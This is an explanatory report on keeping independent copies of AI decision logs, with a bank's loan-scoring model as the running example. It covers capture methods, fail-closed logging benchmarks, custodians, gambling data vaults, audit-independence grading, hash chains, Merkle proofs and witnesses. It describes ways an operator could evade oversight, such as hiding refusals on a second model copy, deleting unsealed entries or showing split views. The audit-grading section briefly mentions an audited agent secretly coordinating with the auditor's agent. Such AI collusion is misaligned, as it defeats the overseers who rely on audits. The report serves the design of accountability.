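The bank could take the copy inside its loan application, using a code library that runs alongside the scoring model. The library can access all the application's data, including intermediate calculations and the officer's confirmation. However, the bank's developers can alter the library or switch it off, and it misses any decision that another program makes without calling it. Shaw cites a tool, guardscope, that measures such gaps by comparing the actions an agent carried out, as recorded by the operating system's kernel, with the actions the agent's controls checked.

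A gateway is a server that passes requests to the AI system and returns its replies. One gateway can cover many applications, including a vendor's model whose code the bank can't change. It records the requests and replies, but not the calculations in between. It also misses overnight batch jobs that reach the model by another route, and an officer's later decision in a different program. Shaw mentions an industry report on a gateway that let traffic continue when logging failed. That gateway's first audit queue silently lost data in production.

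The custodian could instead install its own equipment in the path of the traffic. The bank would then have no access to the recording software, which makes this the most independent option. But the equipment only receives the traffic that the bank sends through it, and it can't read encrypted messages without the keys. A bank that wanted to hide some refusals could run a second copy of the model on another server. The custodian would need another source, such as the number of refusal letters the bank sent, to notice that records were missing.

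Emirdag's draft leaves the choice of capture method open, but with any method the operator's own software captures the action, removes sensitive fields and signs the record before the custodian receives it. The custodian's independence therefore protects the record only after it leaves the operator's systems. A false entry made before that would reach both the operator's log and the custodian's, as with the transactions that Fujitsu could insert through a branch's counter system.

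Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest remote attestation as a partial remedy. It provides evidence, often backed by hardware, of which software was running when a record was made and how that software was configured. It could show that the bank hadn't swapped the approved recording software for another version, but not that every loan decision went through that software.

For the loan system, combining a library in the application with an independent count at the gateway looks sensible. The library would provide the detail, and the count would make it harder to leave decisions out.

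### No record, no decision

Many systems answer first and write the log a moment later. If the system crashes in between, the decision stands but no record of it survives. In Shaw's example, an agent with permission to issue refunds pays out $450 just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When the database restarts, its chain of hashes still passes every check, because losing the newest entries only shortens the chain.

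In a "no record, no decision" design, also called fail-closed, the system has to store the record safely before it gives an answer. If it can't, it returns an error instead. Beshane and Shaw each built one and measured the overhead, though neither involved an outside custodian.

Beshane's prototype evaluates a request against a fixed policy, gives the record the next number in the sequence, and adds it to a file. It then returns a signed confirmation showing whether the record has reached the disk. A power cut can erase a record that hasn't, because computers usually keep new data in memory for a while before saving it. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests to avoid a gap in the sequence.

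Shaw's system, Oathpost, controls what AI agents may do. An agent must send it a request before each tool call. Oathpost checks the request against the organisation's policy, saves the decision in a database and only then replies.

| Test | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Beshane, policy check without a record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Beshane, record written but perhaps still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
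| Beshane, record saved to disk | 16 ms | about 242 |
| Shaw, whole decision with record saved to disk | 28 ms at low load | 58.5 |

Beshane and Shaw used different machines and measured different tasks, so their figures don't show which design performs better. Beshane's figures come from tests with four parallel workers. Shaw's 58.5 is the median, across repetitions, of the highest rate at which 99% of answers arrived within half a second. That rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9.

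Beshane's prototype ran about 112 times slower when it saved each record to disk than when it kept records in memory. Extra workers didn't help, because records had to join the sequence one at a time. With eight workers, throughput stayed roughly the same and the median delay doubled to 32 ms. Beshane deserves some credit for reporting these results candidly after the released prototype of an earlier version of the paper failed to reproduce that version's published performance.

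An applicant wouldn't notice a delay of 16 or 28 ms. Limited throughput is more of a problem. A bank making 2 million automated decisions a day averages 23 a second, which both systems could handle in these tests. If the bank made them all within eight working hours, the rate would be 69 a second, more than Shaw's system could sustain in one sequence. The bank could split its records into several sequences. In Shaw's tests, four customers with separate sequences together completed about 274 decisions a second at full load.

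Beshane's failure tests covered damage to the stored file. When the prototype restarted, it removed an unfinished final record but would not open a file with a complete but corrupted record or a gap in the numbering. It checked and read back 100,000 records in just under a second.

Shaw's tests were more demanding. They included 13 kinds of fault, among them crashes, frozen programs, broken network connections and a full disk. Shaw ran the test five times with each fault and five times without any, sending 155,946 requests in total. A separate checker kept its own list of the 125,112 decisions it received and compared it with the log. Every decision had exactly one matching record.

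To check that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw changed a database setting so that the system replied before the record was saved to disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each, but the hash chains still looked intact.

The tests all ran on one laptop, Shaw built both the system and the checker, and nobody cut the power or tried to cheat. The results are good evidence that the design survives ordinary software failures, but little evidence of how it would handle a dishonest operator. Shaw points out that such an operator could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them. At times, several hundred entries were not yet covered.

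The faults also produced records of decisions that had no effect. In 287 cases the system logged a decision but the answer never arrived, and 4,548 answers came after the two-second limit that the agent's software normally allows. An investigator who finds "payment approved" in such a log can't assume that anyone made the payment. The operator needs a second record, made after the action, to show that it happened.

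Stopping whenever the log fails is sometimes less safe than continuing. A bank can make a loan applicant wait ten minutes, but a hospital may not want its emergency alerts to stop because a disk is full. Oathpost also has a mode that lets the action go ahead and leaves a marker that no decision was recorded for it. This mode is the default, so a customer who wants the strict guarantee has to switch to the mode that stops.

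Neither paper tested a system that waits for a receipt from an outside custodian, but Shaw's results suggest how much the wait could slow decisions. Each record blocked the sequence for about 13 ms. If the system also waited 30 ms for a custodian's receipt before starting the next record, it could handle about 23 decisions a second, which is the bank's average rate and leaves no extra capacity for busy periods. Shaw also tested a 50 ms delay in each direction between the system and its database. Because each record needed several exchanges with the database, throughput fell to about one decision a second. A practical mirror log would probably save each record locally before answering and send it to the custodian in a batch soon afterwards, so the bank would briefly hold the only copy.

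### Four scopes of copying

The custodian doesn't have to receive everything. The table compares four options, assuming the bank has lost its own log or refuses to produce it. The sizes are based on 2 million decisions a day and 5 kB per full record.

| What the bank copies | What an investigator could still establish | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every record in full | Almost everything the bank's log would have shown | 10 GB a day |
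| Structured fields only | Figures, version, result and officer's action, but no messages or notes | About 1 GB a day at 500 bytes each |
| A window around an incident | Everything inside the window, nothing outside it | 69 MB per ten minutes |
| A commitment only | That some record existed at that time | 64 MB a day |

For a scoring model, structured fields preserve nearly as much as full copies. An investigator would know the applicant's income, the score and the pass mark, and could check whether the refusal followed the bank's policy. For the mortgage chatbot that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the fields might show the time and the model version, but they would omit the advice the customer is complaining about, because it is free text.

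Copying only a window of records around an event works for a car crash, and the file in the Benavides case was roughly such a window. A loan refusal has no comparable moment to trigger copying. Even if every refusal triggered a copy, the custodian would have no record of approvals, and an investigator would need both to find out whether the bank treated similar applicants differently.

As with Tesla's crash file, a commitment could verify a record that the bank still had but couldn't replace a lost one. To guard against loss, the bank could send the applicant a copy of the record with the refusal letter, along with any secret value that went into the hash. The applicant could then prove what the record contained without the bank's help.

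A full copy of 2,000,000 records a day, at 5,000 bytes each, takes up 10 GB a day, or 3.65 TB a year. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so storing one hash per record instead takes 64 MB a day, or about 23 GB a year, which is 156 times less. With the 256-byte commitments that Kroll and colleagues mention, the daily total would be 512 MB. A custodian could store even less by accepting one hash for a large batch of records, but checking a single decision would then take more work.

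Sending full copies of the bank's records would need an average connection of only about 1 megabit per second, so data volume is not a strong reason to prefer hashes for a scoring model. It could become one for AI agents. Sharif gives each step its own record and advises a maximum of 64 kB per record. Two million records of that size a day would take up roughly 130 GB, and an agent might create dozens of them for a single loan.

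The bank could also combine the options by sending structured fields for every decision together with a hash of the full record. This would take a little over 1 GB a day. The custodian could then answer most questions about a refusal by itself and check the free text against the hash whenever the bank or the applicant produced it.

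## Who holds the copy

A custodian outside the bank has to receive its records, keep them for years and produce them on request. It must be able to resist pressure from the bank and from the government, which may want to read the records or may want no one to read them. It also needs a steady income, staff who can run a large database, and rules on who pays if the records leak or disappear.

### Possible custodians

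| Custodian | Independence from the bank | Independence from government | Competence | Funding | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Good, unless it approved the system | Limited | Knows banking, may lack data engineers | Levy or taxes | Often protected from claims |
| New public body | Good | Depends on its founding law | Has to be built up | Levy or taxes | Set by its founding law |
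| Court-supervised archive | Good | Good where courts are independent | Knows evidence, not databases | Court budget or fees | Hard to sue |
| Licensed private trustee | Poor if the bank chooses and pays it | Fairly good, but the state can withdraw its licence | Can hire specialists | Fees | Contract and insurance, but may go bankrupt |
| Several holders | Very good | Good if some are outside government | Mixed | Highest total cost | Hard to tell who was at fault |

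The bank's regulator is the obvious candidate, because it understands credit decisions and can already inspect the bank. The European Commission similarly runs a database to which online platforms send their moderation decisions. But a regulator that approved a scoring model may be reluctant to find later that the model wrongly refused thousands of people. The regulator may also be hard to sue. British law, for example, exempts the Financial Conduct Authority from most claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith.

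Many operators have no sector regulator with the necessary staff. An employer that screens CVs with AI, for example, doesn't usually need a licence to hire people. A new public body could cover such employers as well as banks, and would have no earlier approvals to defend. But it would hold records of people's loans, job applications and perhaps medical care in one place, which would attract hackers and tempt the government to use the data for other purposes.

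Courts already keep evidence under seal for particular cases. Storing 2 million records a day from one bank would be a different job, and a court would probably hire a contractor. If the archive then lost a file, a judge might have to rule on the court's own mistake. It seems more practical for a court to control access to encrypted records that somebody else stores.

A private trustee can hire the right people, buy insurance and accept liability by contract. The proposed vehicle data trustee is one example. But a bank that chooses and pays its trustee has a reason to prefer one that never complains about late or missing records. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers chose and paid them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning trustees to banks and paying the trustees from a levy on the whole industry. The licence would also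 have to provide for another custodian to take over the records if the trustee went bankrupt.

These bodies could share the work. The bank could send encrypted records to a trustee and split the key between the trustee, the regulator and a court, so that any two of them could open a record but none could alone. It could also send the hashes to all three. Nobody could then pass off an altered record without the help of every holder. At 64 MB a day, extra copies of the hashes cost very little, but each extra copy of the full records is another place from which the data can leak.

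For the loan system, having the regulator assign a trustee and storing hashes elsewhere looks like the best compromise. This keeps the bank from choosing its own custodian and doesn't give the government a readable copy of everyone's loan applications.

### When the operator is a public authority

If a benefits agency uses AI to select claimants for fraud investigations, a mirror log adds little when its custodian answers to the same minister as the agency. The British government owned the Post Office throughout the Horizon prosecutions, so a government department holding copies of the branch records would have had an interest in the outcome.

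A court or a national audit office that reports to parliament would be a better choice. In the European Union, a data protection authority could also hold the copy, because EU law requires it to be independent of the government. But the authority might later have to decide whether the mirror log itself broke data protection law, and would then be judging its own work.

A private trustee is independent of a public agency only if the government can't easily dismiss it. A ministry that renews the trustee's contract every year could decline to do so after an embarrassing disclosure. A long fixed term and a budget set by parliament would help protect the trustee. For police or intelligence records, security rules may exclude private companies, which makes a court-supervised archive more plausible despite its technical weaknesses.

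Public authorities can also publish commitments in a newspaper or official gazette, as Kroll and colleagues described. Once thousands of people have the printed hash, no minister can withdraw it. The agency would still need to keep a copy of the full records elsewhere in case it lost its own.

### The Dutch gambling vault

The Netherlands has a working version of the sealed vault, although it records online gambling, not AI decisions. Since the legal market opened in October 2021, every licensed casino and betting site has had to maintain a *controledatabank* (CDB). *Specifications for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023), from the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa), contains the rules. The latest version appears to be 1.1, from June 2023.

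When a player deposits €50, the operator's system registers the payment and must extract the entry immediately. The operator then has 30 minutes to place it in the vault, unless the rules set a different time for that type of record. Ksa's computers collect the files automatically.

The operator builds, owns and runs the vault, and presumably pays for it. The final store must be in the Netherlands and physically separate from the gambling system, though both may be in the same data centre. Neither the operator nor a regulator may modify data there. To correct a mistake, the operator must send a replacement or a cancellation.

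Ksa and the tax authority have separate files and access. Ksa also had a folder for its work on money laundering but stopped using it on 25 April 2023, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Praktische Toelichting Controledatabank (CDB)*, a practical guide for operators. The data must stay in the vault for at least 12 months, and the operator must keep a backup.

Besides payments, the vault holds records of players' limits, gambling sessions, bets, complaints and the operator's interventions, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Data model for the CDB* (2023). Players appear under pseudonyms. Version 1.11 of the data model took effect in December 2024, according to SBC News' *KSA*.

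Until Ksa collects a file, the only vault copy is on a machine that the operator's staff maintain. The ban on changing that copy depends on access controls, activity logs and periodic assessments. Ksa can also inspect the vault and seal its room. After collection, Ksa has a copy that the operator can't reach. Denmark's gambling regulator adds a cryptographic seal to a similar vault.

Ksa's dispute with Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned company, shows how much work a custodian may have to do. Kansspelautoriteit (2023) describes the dispute in a binding instruction to the company. Within about two months of the market's opening, Ksa was complaining that data was incorrect and that Holland Casino was resending players' entire histories whenever something changed. In September 2022, the company completed only 7 of 16 cases in a five-day test of its connection. The next month, Ksa announced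 that it intended to suspend the licence.

A longer trial in January 2023 went little better. The data failed on six of eight points, and Ksa couldn't process any of it for several days because delivery was interrupted twice. Another check in May found deposits and payouts recorded at exactly the same moment, transactions on accounts that players hadn't finished registering, and limits that took effect before anyone had requested them.

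Holland Casino replied that it had fixed the earlier problems and that some of Ksa's instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. It also defended sending its daily report within 30 minutes of completing it, at around 01:30. Ksa insisted on a deadline of 30 minutes after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, partly to prevent manipulation. Ksa didn't suspend the licence, because the company was cooperating and a milder measure was available. In June 2023 it gave Holland Casino six weeks to comply.

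Ksa found these errors because it could read the data. A custodian with only hashes would have missed them, since the hashes would have been valid even though the transactions were impossible. But reading the data also meant that Ksa ended up providing something like technical support to Holland Casino, which had left much of the work to subcontractors. One subcontractor told Ksa that it couldn't detect the errors because it couldn't see what Holland Casino had put in the vault.

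In July 2025, Ksa ran automated data-quality checks on every active licence holder and found at least one possible fault at each, according to its 2025 annual report (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026). Focus Gaming News' *Dutch regulator intensifies supervision of gaming operators’ control databases* reported that these possible faults varied in nature, severity and frequency. Ksa told the operators to fix them quickly and checked again in October.

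By then every operator had started work on the faults, according to the annual report. SBC News reported that all of them had corrected the faults, but the same article mentioned that a few still needed extra attention, so the annual report's version is probably right. Ksa plans to repeat the checks every quarter.

Ksa found possible faults everywhere almost four years after the market opened, which is not reassuring. But an unchecked mirror log could have had the same faults without anyone knowing. A custodian for AI records should probably budget for such checks from the start.

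The vault's data have been useful despite their flaws. In 2023, Ksa used the vault to identify two operators with young adult customers who had suffered extreme losses, then examined the operators' files on those players. It fined both operators in early 2025. In a sanction decision of May 2026, Kansspelautoriteit (2026) describes inspectors using vault data to choose ten players' files for investigation. The inspectors still needed the operator's own files to establish what it had done for each player. *Tweede meting effecten op de online gokmarkt*, a study of new gambling rules, also used vault data, from 29 operators between July 2024 and May 2025.

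The Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa) gets much of its power from controlling entry to the market. Its 2023 annual report, *2023 aan de hand van wettelijke opdrachten*, records that nine applicants withdrew after failing to complete the vault's connection test in time. Ksa refused two more because of serious faults, mainly in their vaults. It granted only four online licences that year. A custodian of hiring records would have no such sanction against an employer that doesn't need a licence to use AI.

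A licence can also end while people still need the records. Rules in the Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch government gazette, require anyone applying for a licence from January 2026 to explain how they will meet their duties for vault data when the licence ends. *The Dutch KSA Renews Eight Online Licences* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Ksa renewed Holland Casino's licence until September 2031, so the casino won't face that question soon.

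A bank could copy most of this design, but not the 12-month minimum, which would barely cover an applicant who complains after a year.

### An outsider with access to a broker's records

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used a lighter arrangement that also predates AI decision logs. Its Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep records such as customer orders and business emails, many of them for three or six years. In 1997, the SEC let brokers store these records electronically, provided nobody could rewrite or erase them during the required period.

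A broker that kept records only electronically also had to find an outside party that could access its storage and download the records. This party signed an undertaking to supply them to regulators if the broker failed to. The SEC could then turn to this party if the broker collapsed or refused to cooperate.

The outsider didn't have to keep its own copy, so its access was useful only while the broker's storage survived. It also couldn't supply records that had never entered the system. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after employees discussed business on personal phones, including over WhatsApp, and the firm didn't preserve the messages.

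Brokers objected to the cost of the arrangement and said it was a security risk, because an outsider that could download a firm's records at any time gave hackers another way in and might leak the records itself. They also argued that the requirement suited older storage systems and that their own staff could retrieve data from modern ones more easily. In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing the outside party with a senior officer of the broker. The final amendment, adopted in October 2022, lets the broker choose either one. The officer must have access to the records and personally undertake to provide them, and may appoint specialists to help.

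The amendment also lets a broker replace storage that can't be rewritten with a system that keeps a full, time-stamped history of changes and deletions, from which an examiner can recreate the original record.

These changes make sense if the main problem is retrieving records from a firm that is disorganised or hard to reach. They are less convincing if the firm is suspected of hiding records, because it pays the officer's salary. The SEC can punish an officer who breaks the undertaking, but that won't necessarily recover the records. The security objection also applies to a mirror log. A custodian that receives copies without access to the bank's systems avoids part of the risk, though its own store needs protection.

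### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a protocol for grading how independent an audit of an AI agent is. They published it in September 2026 and have since revised it. Each audit gets three separate scores from 0 to 3, and the lowest is its overall grade.

| Score | Who audits | On which model family | With whose evidence |
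|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | A different family, vendor and tools | Signed records with hashes that an outsider has witnessed |
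| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and an independent route to the data | Records made in hardware that proves which software ran, or with verifiable computation |

The model family matters because an auditor may use AI to search millions of decisions. If the auditor's model is closely related to the bank's, both may miss the same faults. If each model misses a fraction *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss a given fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When each misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% if their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), but 10% if they always miss the same faults (*ρ* = 1).

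The same calculation applies to several custodians. If two custodians each have a 1% chance of losing a record, the chance of losing both copies is 0.01% if the losses are unrelated. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both custodians rent storage from the same cloud company, the chance is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits, not custodians, but their evidence scale also works for the different forms of custody.

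| Form of custody | Evidence grade | Could an outsider replace a record the bank had lost? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own log | 1 | No |
| An outsider with access to the bank's storage | 1 | Only if it survives in that storage |
| A sealed vault that the bank runs, before anyone collects data or hashes | 1 | Only if it survives in the vault |
| The same vault, with signed records and their hashes lodged outside | 2 | Only if it survives in the vault |
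| A commitment only, for a signed record | 2 | No |
| A full copy of signed records, with hashes witnessed outside | 2 | Yes |

On this scale, the Dutch vault moves from about 1 to about 2 when Ksa collects the data. A strict grader would also want signatures and a way to prove nobody had removed or reordered entries.

The scale measures who could have changed a record unnoticed, not whether the record would survive, so a commitment and a full copy both get a 2.

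An independent custodian alone cannot raise the evidence to grade 3, because the bank could still falsify a record before signing it. Grade 3 requires protection where the record is made, such as the remote attestation that Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest. Even attestation proves only which software ran, not that its output was correct.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would catch in an agent that checks invoices. They considered four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, an operator rewriting the log, and secret coordination between the audited agent and the auditor's agent. All the detection rates come from a model with chosen inputs, not from injecting these faults into real systems and counting how many an auditor found.

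In the model, an internal team using the same model family and the provider's logs catches and reports 5.9% of the faults of the first two kinds that the agent missed. That figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible inputs. The team catches none of the other two kinds.

A comparison between two stronger audits isolates the effect of custody, since both have an auditor appointed by a regulator and the best score for model independence. The auditor catches no rewritten logs or secret coordination when it has only the provider's logs, but catches at least 85.9% of every kind of fault when it has grade 2 evidence. This is weaker support for an outside copy than it appears, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that rewritten logs and secret coordination are invisible without tamper-evident records. The direction of the result is reasonable, at least for rewritten logs, but the size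 of the improvement is not evidence about real audits.

The model's results also support publishing all three scores instead of only the lowest. An internal team with top scores for model family and evidence has an overall grade of 1 but catches 51.6% of faults in the worst case. An audit that scores 2 on everything has a higher grade but catches 45.8% in the worst case. If the possible faults include inventing records before anyone commits to them, every audit with an evidence grade below 3 catches none in the worst case.

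The measured results that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite are more modest. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. If each judge missed 10% of faults, two judges would both miss about 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. But these judges evaluated generated text rather than auditing a company's decisions.

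The other measurements come from a company that applied the protocol to its own service for verifying web pages. It made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public addresses and excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the maximum its software would read. A hash of such a page can cover only the beginning of the page even when it is correctly signed and witnessed.

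Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. A custodian could ask the bank for a similar statement with every batch. For instance, if the bank disclosed that it had excluded applications that staff decided by hand, an investigator would know not to treat the mirror log as a complete list of refusals.

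## How tampering with either copy is detected

Suppose the bank's copy of the March refusal gives the applicant's score as 571, but the custodian's copy gives 617, which is above the pass mark of 600. Comparing the copies reveals the difference, but a court also has to find out which copy was changed. It needs evidence that was created at the time of the decision and that neither side could later alter alone. Hashes and signatures can provide this evidence, and a few bytes can cover millions of records.

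### Hash chains

If the bank stores a separate hash beside each record, it can delete a record and its hash together without leaving a trace. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value *h*₀, such as a row of zeros. The last hash, or tip, depends on every record and on their order. If the bank changes the third of eight records, *h*₃ through *h*₈ all change.

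Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different sequences can't have the same tip unless someone finds a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. The proof works backwards from the tip. If two chains end in the same hash, either the last step had the same input in both chains, or the two inputs are a collision. If the inputs were the same, the previous hashes were also the same, and the argument repeats one step earlier. Two chains of equal length with different records must differ at some step, and that step gives a collision, which nobody has found for SHA-256.

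The proof is less rigorous for chains of different lengths. When both chains are traced backwards, the shorter one reaches its starting value first, so the longer one must contain a hash equal to that value. Finding such a hash is also impractical, but it is a different problem from finding a collision. Signing the number of records together with the tip avoids this case.

A hash chain doesn't help detect tampering by the bank if the bank holds the only copy, because the bank could alter a record and rebuild the chain. Kao's prototype took 28.4 microseconds to hash and sign one event on a single processor core. At roughly that speed, the bank could rebuild a day's chain of 2 million records in about a minute, or a year's chain in under six hours.

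Once the custodian has the tip, the bank can no longer rewrite the records it covers without being detected. If the bank sends *h*₈ at noon, any later change to the first eight records produces a different *h*₈. The custodian would also notice if the bank lost its newest entries, which no one could detect from the chain alone. But the bank can still rewrite anything it recorded after noon until it sends the next tip, so it should send tips often.

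A chain is an awkward way to prove a single record's place in the log. To show that the refusal was the third of a million records, the bank would have to give the court *h*₂, the refusal and all 999,997 later records. At 5 kB each, that is about 5 GB of other people's loan applications. The bank could build the chain from hashes of the records instead, which would keep the applications private, but the court would still need about 32 MB of hashes.

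### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reduces many records to a single hash by hashing them in pairs. With eight records, the bank first hashes each one to get N1 to N8. It joins N1 and N2 and hashes the result to get N12, does the same with the other pairs, and repeats the process with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains.

```
                    root
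              /              \
         N1234                N5678
        /     \              /     \
      N12     N34          N56     N78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    N1  N2  N3  N4       N5  N6  N7  N8
```

Suppose the refusal is record 3, and the custodian already has the root with the bank's signature. The bank can prove that the refusal belongs to the tree by giving the court the record and three hashes, N4, N12 and N5678. This is an *inclusion proof*. The court then makes four calculations:

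1. It hashes record 3 to get N3.
2. It joins N3 and N4 and hashes them to get N34.
3. It joins N12 and N34 and hashes them to get N1234.
4. It joins N1234 and N5678 and hashes them to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, the record is the one the bank signed for. If someone had changed the score, N3 would be different, and so would every result after it. The court does not need to see the other seven records.

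A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree still contains all the records of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the custodian received a root when there were only six records. There was no N78 then, so the old root was simply the hash of N1234 and N56. After adding two more records, the bank sends the new root along with N1234, N56 and N78. The custodian checks both roots:

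1. It joins N1234 and N56 and hashes them, which should give the old root.
2. It joins N56 and N78 and hashes them to get N5678.
3. It joins N1234 and N5678 and hashes them, which should give the new root.

Both roots depend on the same N1234 and N56, which cover the first six records. If the bank had altered record 2 in the meantime, it would need one value of N1234 to produce the old root and a different value to produce the new one.

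These proofs stay small because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. For *n* records, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a proof for a million records contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. For the 730 million records the bank produces in a year, it contains 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the limit for an inclusion proof.

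This limit and the exact method come from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a standard for public logs of website certificates. The standard puts a 0 byte in front of each record before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could join N1 and N2 and present the result as a record, because its hash, N12, is in the tree.

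An odd number of records can also make the root ambiguous. When the last hash on a level of the tree has no partner, Beshane's prototype repeats it, so three records produce the same root as the same three followed by a copy of the last. The prototype therefore signs the number of records as well as the root and checks every proof against that number. Laurie and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by leaving the tree uneven.

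### Receipts

With a Merkle tree, one receipt can cover a batch of records. The bank signs the root, the number of records and the time. The custodian checks the signature and the root's consistency with the previous root, then issues the receipt. Each side then holds the other's signature, so the custodian can't later deny that it accepted the root.

Certificate Transparency uses receipts on a large scale, though for a different purpose. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued fake certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used one to intercept the Gmail connections of people in Iran.

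Certification authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, where Google can look for certificates it never ordered. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack receipts from approved logs. These logs developed from version 1 of the standard, which uses the same kind of tree. Version 2.0 has experimental status.

The log immediately returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. After that period, anyone with the receipt can ask for an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the log's operator broke its promise. Laurie and colleagues point out that a bad certificate can stay out of view for up to twice the maximum merge delay, because the log may also answer requests with a root that is up to one merge delay old.

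A custodian could do the same for loan records, sending a receipt for each one and building the tree once an hour. A record might then take two hours to become available for checking, which seems acceptable for a loan that someone may dispute a year later.

A browser that asks the log for a proof reveals which website its user is visiting, so in the standard, Laurie and colleagues prefer the website to supply the proof. The bank could similarly send an applicant the inclusion proof with the refusal letter. The applicant would then need only the signed root, which the custodian could publish, to check the proof without telling anyone.

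### Split views and witnesses

Nothing described so far stops a custodian from keeping two trees. It could give a regulator's inspector a root for the original records and give the court a root for a tree in which it has changed the applicant's score. Both would receive valid signatures and proofs, so neither would have reason to be suspicious. This is a *split view*, also known as equivocation. A bank could do the same by showing its auditor one log and sending the custodian another.

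Kao calls one of the paper's security properties "non-equivocation", but the proof doesn't rule out this attack. It shows only that different histories have different tips, so different people could still receive different tips.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the checks in their standard can't rule out a split view, in which a log shows different versions of itself to different users. Users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They could detect a split view by comparing the roots they have received, which is called "gossip", but the standard doesn't define how to do this.

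If both roots cover the same number of records, the inspector and the court can compare them directly. Two different roots signed by the custodian then prove misconduct, and nobody has to read a loan application. If the inspector's root covers six records and the court's covers eight, they have to ask the custodian for a consistency proof, which it can't produce if it has two conflicting trees. The custodian could still blame a technical fault, so failing to produce the proof is weaker evidence than two conflicting signed roots.

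The inspector and the court may not think to compare roots, so it is safer to have outside witnesses do it in advance. A witness keeps the last root it accepted. When the custodian produces a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root if the proof is valid. Courts and applicants then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Sigsum, a public log for signed checksums, uses witnesses this way, although the Certificate Transparency standard doesn't include them.

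A witness handles only roots and proofs of about a kilobyte, so a university or a consumer organisation could act as one without access to personal data. If the bank deposits its hashes with a trustee, a regulator and a court, they could also act as witnesses, but only if they compare the hashes they receive.

Suppose a root needs signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the custodian needs 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If a root needs three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness may be enough for a split view. If it needs four out of five, the custodian must corrupt at least three witnesses, but no new root can be accepted whenever two are offline.

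### Denmark's gambling seal

Denmark has used a simpler method for online gambling since 2012. Like the Dutch vault, it doesn't involve AI. The Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) describe a "Tamper Token", which seals the data that a betting site or online casino keeps in its own storage, known as SAFE. It works in four steps:

1. The operator asks the gambling authority for a token. The authority returns a token number, a starting value and a planned closing time, 24 hours later in the published examples.
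2. The operator saves its game data in numbered files, for most games at least every five minutes if there have been any transactions. It calculates a keyed checksum of the first file, using the starting value as the key.
3. The result becomes the key for the second file, and so on.
4. The operator closes the token by sending the authority the last result.

The checksum, HMAC-SHA256, is a kind of hash that nobody can calculate without the key. The formula resembles the hash chain's:

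*m*ᵢ = HMAC(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *f*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is file number *i* and *m*₀ is the starting value. The Ministry of Taxation's example has three files and a starting value that begins fb99919c. The three results begin 148f1bc4, a79953be and 1b14a1da, and the operator reports the last one. The closing value always has 64 characters, however many files it covers.

Casinos with physical gaming machines have used the same seal. The *Instructions for technical requirements for casinos* (2012) require the operator to finish packing the files before closing the token, because the authority usually collects them soon afterwards.

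The token is still in use. Amendments by the Danish Gambling Authority (2025) require operators to use TLS 1.3, a recent encryption standard for internet connections, whenever they contact the token service. These amendments do not change the calculation, although an amendment between 2012 and 2025 might have. The Authority now sets the format of the game data in a separate rulebook.

Once the authority has the files, it can check them against the closing value by repeating the calculation from the starting value. If the results match, the authority has exactly the files the operator sealed, in the same order. If they don't match, somebody has changed a file or the operator made a mistake, but the closing value doesn't show which file is wrong. Without the files, the closing value proves very little, because it doesn't show what they contain or how many there are, and an operator could send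 64 random characters.

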